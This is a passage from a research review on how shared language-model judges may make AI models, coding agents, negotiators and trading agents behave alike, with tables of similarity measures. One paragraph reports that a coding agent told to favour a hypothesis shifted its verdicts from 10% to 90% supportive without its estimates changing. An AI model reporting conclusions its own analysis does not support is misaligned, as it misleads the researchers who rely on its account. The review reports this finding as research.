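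provided that $q$ is below a half. The bound holds for at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets. With $q$ at 5%, $\rho$ at 1% and three models, it is 0.8%, compared with 5% for one model. Algorithms this stable need a lot of data, so splitting is usually cheaper. Judges built on similar pretrained models have more in common than the theory assumes, and Cohen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

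### A shared panel is still a shared judge

Pooling judges may make rewards more accurate without keeping agents different. In the earlier example of ten developers, each judge has a 5% chance of missing a fault, in which case its agents learn it. Suppose that with probability 0.44 all the judges share a single outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. Each pair of judges then has the correlation that Kohli found on RewardBench.

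| | Expected number of faulty agents | Chance that at least one is faulty | Chance that all ten are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared judge | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten separate judges | 0.5 | 25% | 2.2% |
| One shared panel of three, by majority | 0.26 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The panel roughly halves the expected number of faulty agents. If the judges' errors were independent, it would reduce that number to 0.07, the figure behind the case for a pooled judge. Using nine judges instead of three would lower the panel's chance of missing the fault only from 2.6% to 2.2%. Separate judges do not reduce the expected number of faulty agents, and because their errors are correlated, there is still a 2.2% chance that every agent is faulty. On these assumptions, the panel protects better against error, though it is slightly more likely to leave all ten agents faulty.

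A panel's effect on strategy depends on whether its judges agree. The two refund agents discussed earlier started at a distance of 0.50 and moved to 0.98 (at $\beta = 0.25$) when one's judge rewarded asking the customer a question and the other's rewarded passing the case on. If both developers use the average of those two judges instead, the distance is 0.45, slightly less than before training. Adding a third judge that also rewards asking the question reduces the distance to 0.27. With the same three judges at $\beta = 0.1$, the distance is 0.05. The minority judge then has almost no effect, and both agents nearly always ask the question.

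A panel can therefore make agents more alike by settling disagreements the same way for everyone. Developers who want variety would have to use different panels or weight the members differently, and the members would have to disagree about the behaviour in question. None of these pooling experiments tested whether such differences would stop policies from different starting models from becoming alike.

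A developer may reduce the errors that judges share more by adding evidence that doesn't come from a language model than by adding another judge. Li and colleagues tried several ways to stop GPT-4 from favouring models trained on its text. Compared with human judgments of the same answers, GPT-4 initially preferred those models wrongly more often than it rejected them wrongly, by 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this gap, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

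## How alike models' answers and agents' strategies are

Researchers have often measured how alike finished models are but have rarely tested why. None of the studies below varied the judge, so none can isolate its effect. They do show how much similarity there is to explain, and whether it lies in style, strategy or error.

### Twenty-five models and a river

The best-known measurement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users and selected 100 for testing, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In the main analysis, 25 models answered each request 50 times. The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and compared the embeddings. Similarity is near 1 for texts with nearly the same content and near 0 for unrelated texts.

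When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models (0.82). When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but they did not test either.

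They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four language-model judges. The scores tracked human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with each other. In training, a shared judge that prefers one of two equally good answers pushes every model toward that answer.

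Some of this drop would occur with any judge. When answers are almost equally good, noise makes up more of the difference between their ratings, so the correlation falls even if the judge is as accurate as before. The test also compared judges with people, not with each other, so it doesn't show whether another judge would have favoured the same answer.

### What two different ideas score

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that any two sensible answers to the same request would score far higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as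 a thief. It used Jiang and colleagues' data from 43 models and identified different ideas both by having a language model label them and by clustering the embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted into clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
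| Same request, same model (original study) | not given | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. Even so, pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some real similarity remains, according to the reanalysis. But that row compares answers from the same model, so it is evidence more of diversity collapse than of convergence. The averages for different models start at 0.71, about what two different ideas score, so models at the low end of the range might have few ideas in common.

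Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence by pooling all 1,250 answers to each request and picking out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct ideas, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

The metaphors for time are easier to interpret because they don't depend on embeddings. The reanalysis collected 750 new ones from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them used a river, compared with 90.2% in the original data. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers that the reanalysis examined, although Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster in which time is a weaver. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the reanalysis tested, so models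 are less alike in general than this example suggests.

It is also unclear whether people would be more original. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and neither paper has a set of human answers to compare. The reanalysis reports an attempt to collect some online, but language models seemed to have written most of them. For simpler requests, such as naming a city, Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models gave the same answer far more often than two people did.

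The river is poor evidence of a judge's influence because Fortier and colleagues found that a Llama base model, which had never been trained against a judge, already preferred it. The preference is also partly a default that users can change. When models in the reanalysis were told that they were poets known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% across the 12 topics, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

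### How much agreement to expect

Measurements of strategy have the same problem, because two agents can make the same choice for reasons that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two refund agents handle the same complaints, and each either pays at once or asks a question first. They make the same choice 78% of the time. If agents pay at once with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and choose independently, their expected rate of agreement is

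$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Each agent here pays at once in 70% of cases, so the formula gives an expected agreement of 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. But suppose half the complaints are simple, and each agent pays 95% of those at once and 45% of the complicated ones. Applying the formula to each group and averaging gives 70.5%. If half of the customers with complicated complaints also threaten to leave, and each agent pays 80% of that half at once but only 10% of the other half, expected agreement rises to about 83%.

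| What the baseline allows for | Expected agreement | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 50% | +28 points |
| How often each agent pays at once | 58% | +20 points |
| Also whether the complaint is simple | 70.5% | +7.5 points |
| Also whether the customer threatens to leave | 83% | −5 points |

The agents' behavior is the same in every row, but they look strikingly alike against the first baseline and slightly unlike each other against the last. The right baseline depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If both agents learned from a shared judge to pay customers who threaten to leave, the last baseline counts that behavior as an ordinary feature of the complaints, so the results don't show the judge's effect.

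Jo and colleagues prove that an analyst can always explain agreement away in this way, because for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is detailed enough to account for all of it while treating the models as independent. They recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what counts as ordinary agreement, then trying several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences in the results.

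Jo and colleagues did this for two collections of multiple-choice results. Among 451 mostly open models, a more detailed baseline revealed two groups, which matched who had built the models better than which subjects the models were good at. They conclude that there is some monoculture among these models. Models with the same builder may share a base model, data or a judge, so this doesn't identify the cause. Among 72 better-known models, they could not tell whether there was any monoculture. They add that nobody has yet developed a suitable baseline for free text, which is what most agents produce.

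### Similar content, different form

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* avoids relying on one score by using 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. It compared 18 models on 279 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, with at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure, it calculated the average distance between two answers by the same model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers by different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between random answers from the whole collection ($D_{\text{random}}$). It then combined them as

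$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

$N$ is 1 when different models' answers are as close to each other as one model's own answers are, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the whole answer (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
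| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| How the answer opens | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

By this measure, models give answers with similar content, but each has its own way of opening, wording and formatting them. The content score is high in large part because most of the random pairs are answers to different requests, the same weak comparison that Jiang and colleagues used. In the raw distances, answers by different models are about 1.7 times as far apart in content as answers by one model. The paper uses $N$ only to rank the measures.

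It also asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching. Embedding similarity's correlation with their ratings of similarity in form was 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero. An embedding score can therefore miss much of what a reader would notice.

The paper then followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different families grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between families in content fell by 10% when measured by embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence. Families became more alike in their use of lists, but the difference in how they ended their answers more than doubled.

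Language-model judges became common in training during roughly the same period. If they were pulling all models toward one style, these families should probably have grown closer in more respects than they did. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the five developers may not have shared judges, and the models also changed in size and architecture.

Content and form also don't have to change together during training. Olmo 3's and Tülu 3's answers became more similar in meaning during preference optimization, but by the end of reinforcement learning they differed more than before in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed. Looking only for convergence in style could therefore miss convergence in content.

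### People who write code with AI

Similarity among models is different from similarity among the people who use them. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied similarity among people, using 61,565 public programs that contestants submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests.

The clearest change was in the choice of "random seed", a number that programmers often set to make a program's random steps repeatable. Almost any number works, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

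Burtch then compared programs within each contest using two measures, one based on the literal text of the code and the other on embeddings meant to capture its approach. To check that the measures differed, he wrote test programs that combined five approaches with five naming styles. The text measure grouped programs with the same naming style, and the embeddings grouped those with the same approach.

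After ChatGPT's release, the contestants' code became more alike in wording, but there was no significant change in approach. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. The pattern was the same among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers relying on AI don't explain it.

The result for approach is less certain than the one for wording. On one of Burtch's two measures of variety, the average distance between programs, the confidence interval for approach includes a decline as fast as the one in wording. His other measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs vary, shows a clearer difference between the two trends. Burtch also estimated AI use from the style of code comments. In contests with more estimated AI use, programs were more alike in wording and, to a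 lesser extent, in approach. There may therefore be some convergence in approach that is too small to see in the overall trend.

Models from different developers are close in content but differ in wording, while people who code with AI have become closer in wording but not clearly in approach. The two studies compare different things, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave every model the same request, and each model had to supply both the content and the wording. On Kaggle, many contestants probably use the same few assistants. If each assistant has a consistent style, its users will pick up the same wording even if the assistants remain different from one another.

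Burtch suggests that contestants often tell an assistant which algorithm to use but let it choose the variable names, so only the choices they leave to it become alike. Contestants also compete for rank, which gives them a reason to try something that others haven't. Either source of variety could disappear when people hand the whole task to an agent. The shared habits can't be traced to a judge, because the data don't show which assistant a contestant used or how its developer trained it.

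### Two agents analyse the same data

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the whole task of testing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did this 20 times, without human help or any memory of earlier attempts. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams, chosen at random from 73 that had already analysed the same data.

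The agents' methods varied. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. The conclusions were still similar. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 attempts and Codex in 3, while 8 of 72 human teams did.

The agents also had strategies in common that people did not share. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of statistical models by dividing the number of choices the two models shared by the total number of distinct choices in both. If one model used six choices and another used five, with four in common, the overlap would be 4 / 7, or 0.57.

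| Pair of statistical models | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

By this measure, agents from rival companies had more in common than two human teams did. The agents from both companies tended to use fewer countries than people did, and seldom included Eastern Europe. In every attempt, they planned to compare different sources of immigration data, which none of the human plans mentioned. This is probably the most direct evidence here that agents from different developers converge in strategy, though it comes from a single research question.

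A shared judge is only one possible reason for the similarity. The agents received the same instructions and could search the web, where they may have found the same advice. They also had an earlier published study to follow, and Claude Code used that study's 13 countries in half of its attempts. Human teams had the same resources but brought different training and habits.

The agents differed sharply on other choices. Claude Code usually put two measures of immigration, the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival, into the same main model. Codex kept them separate, as did every human team in the sample. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its attempts and never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each method in 70% of its attempts.

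Claude Code and Codex also made different errors under pressure. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour of it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. Someone who used Codex to check Claude Code's conclusions would therefore have had a good chance of noticing a problem, despite the overlap in the agents' methods.

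### Games and negotiations

Games let researchers compare many more agents. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models were fairly similar in games that reward coordination or thinking ahead. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the average.

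The models differed in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. In games of ten rounds, defecting in the last round is safe because the other player can't retaliate, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth.

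The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or generation did. Anthropic's four frontier models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer is not always a good predictor. Cooperation rose from one generation of Google's models to the next and fell among OpenAI's smaller models.

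These results fit the idea that training makes models more alike where there is a best answer and leaves room for differences where there isn't. They also count against the strongest version of the critics' fear, because the companies' models have not learned a common way of treating a partner, whatever judges, data or methods the companies share. Affonso did not vary the training, so the differences between developers' models could come from the judges, the data or the written principles used to train them.

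*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also found distinct styles of play in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini changed its strategy when the game became more likely to end soon, while a comparable OpenAI model played much the same way throughout. A comparison under only one set of rules could miss this difference.

The evidence for common habits is stronger in bargaining, though much of it is indirect. When Affonso's models bargained with each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% of what was at stake, however cooperative they were in other games. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions out of fairness. It warns that groups can create about the same total value with very different strategies,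 so similar results do not prove similar behaviour.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes behaviour similar to that of the refund agent that never asks a question. In its negotiations, 30% of human strategies involved listening actively and asking about the other side's concerns, but fewer than 5% of any model's did. The models differed in other habits, such as whether they favoured the buyer or the seller. A judge that undervalues questions could produce the gap they share, but so could training data with few examples of such questions. The models the paper names all come from OpenAI, so the result provides little evidence about convergence between developers.

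People's results may still vary even if their agents have similar habits, because users may give those agents different goals and instructions. Ballestero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Imas and others that found no evidence that bargaining through AI made outcomes more alike than bargaining between people.

### Traders with the same information

Similar behaviour could do the most damage in markets, because many traders who buy or sell together can move prices. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, then checked whether the rest of its behaviour correlated with other models' behaviour.

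More capable pairs of models had higher correlations. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models reduces variance only up to a point, as with a panel of correlated judges. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of the remaining behaviour at 0.021 for one model and 0.010 for the average of an unlimited number, which is about the same as for the average of two independent models.

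For their baseline, Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the price gap, so if two models read the same analyst's report and both react sensibly, their reactions count as correlated behaviour. More capable models may simply be better at using the same information. The analysis also has only 21 pairs, all formed from the same seven models, which makes the statistical results look more certain than they are.

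Similar behaviour helped when the information was good. In simulated markets, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then added commentary to every round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders. However, each market used only one kind of model, so these experiments don't show what happens when different models trade together.

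People who use AI may already be acting alike in real markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence from 2026 that access to generative AI has produced algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. People who consult the same model can make similar trades even if models from different developers would give different advice.

Ross and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may push capable models toward similar responses, or that models trained on overlapping data learn to detect the same things. They tested neither explanation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a result relevant to the first. Ten forecasters trained on preferences were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.68 between their forecasts, by the formula for the effective number of judges. To measure how much of that correlation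 came from preference training, researchers would need to compare the same forecasters before and after training, and then train them again with a different judge.
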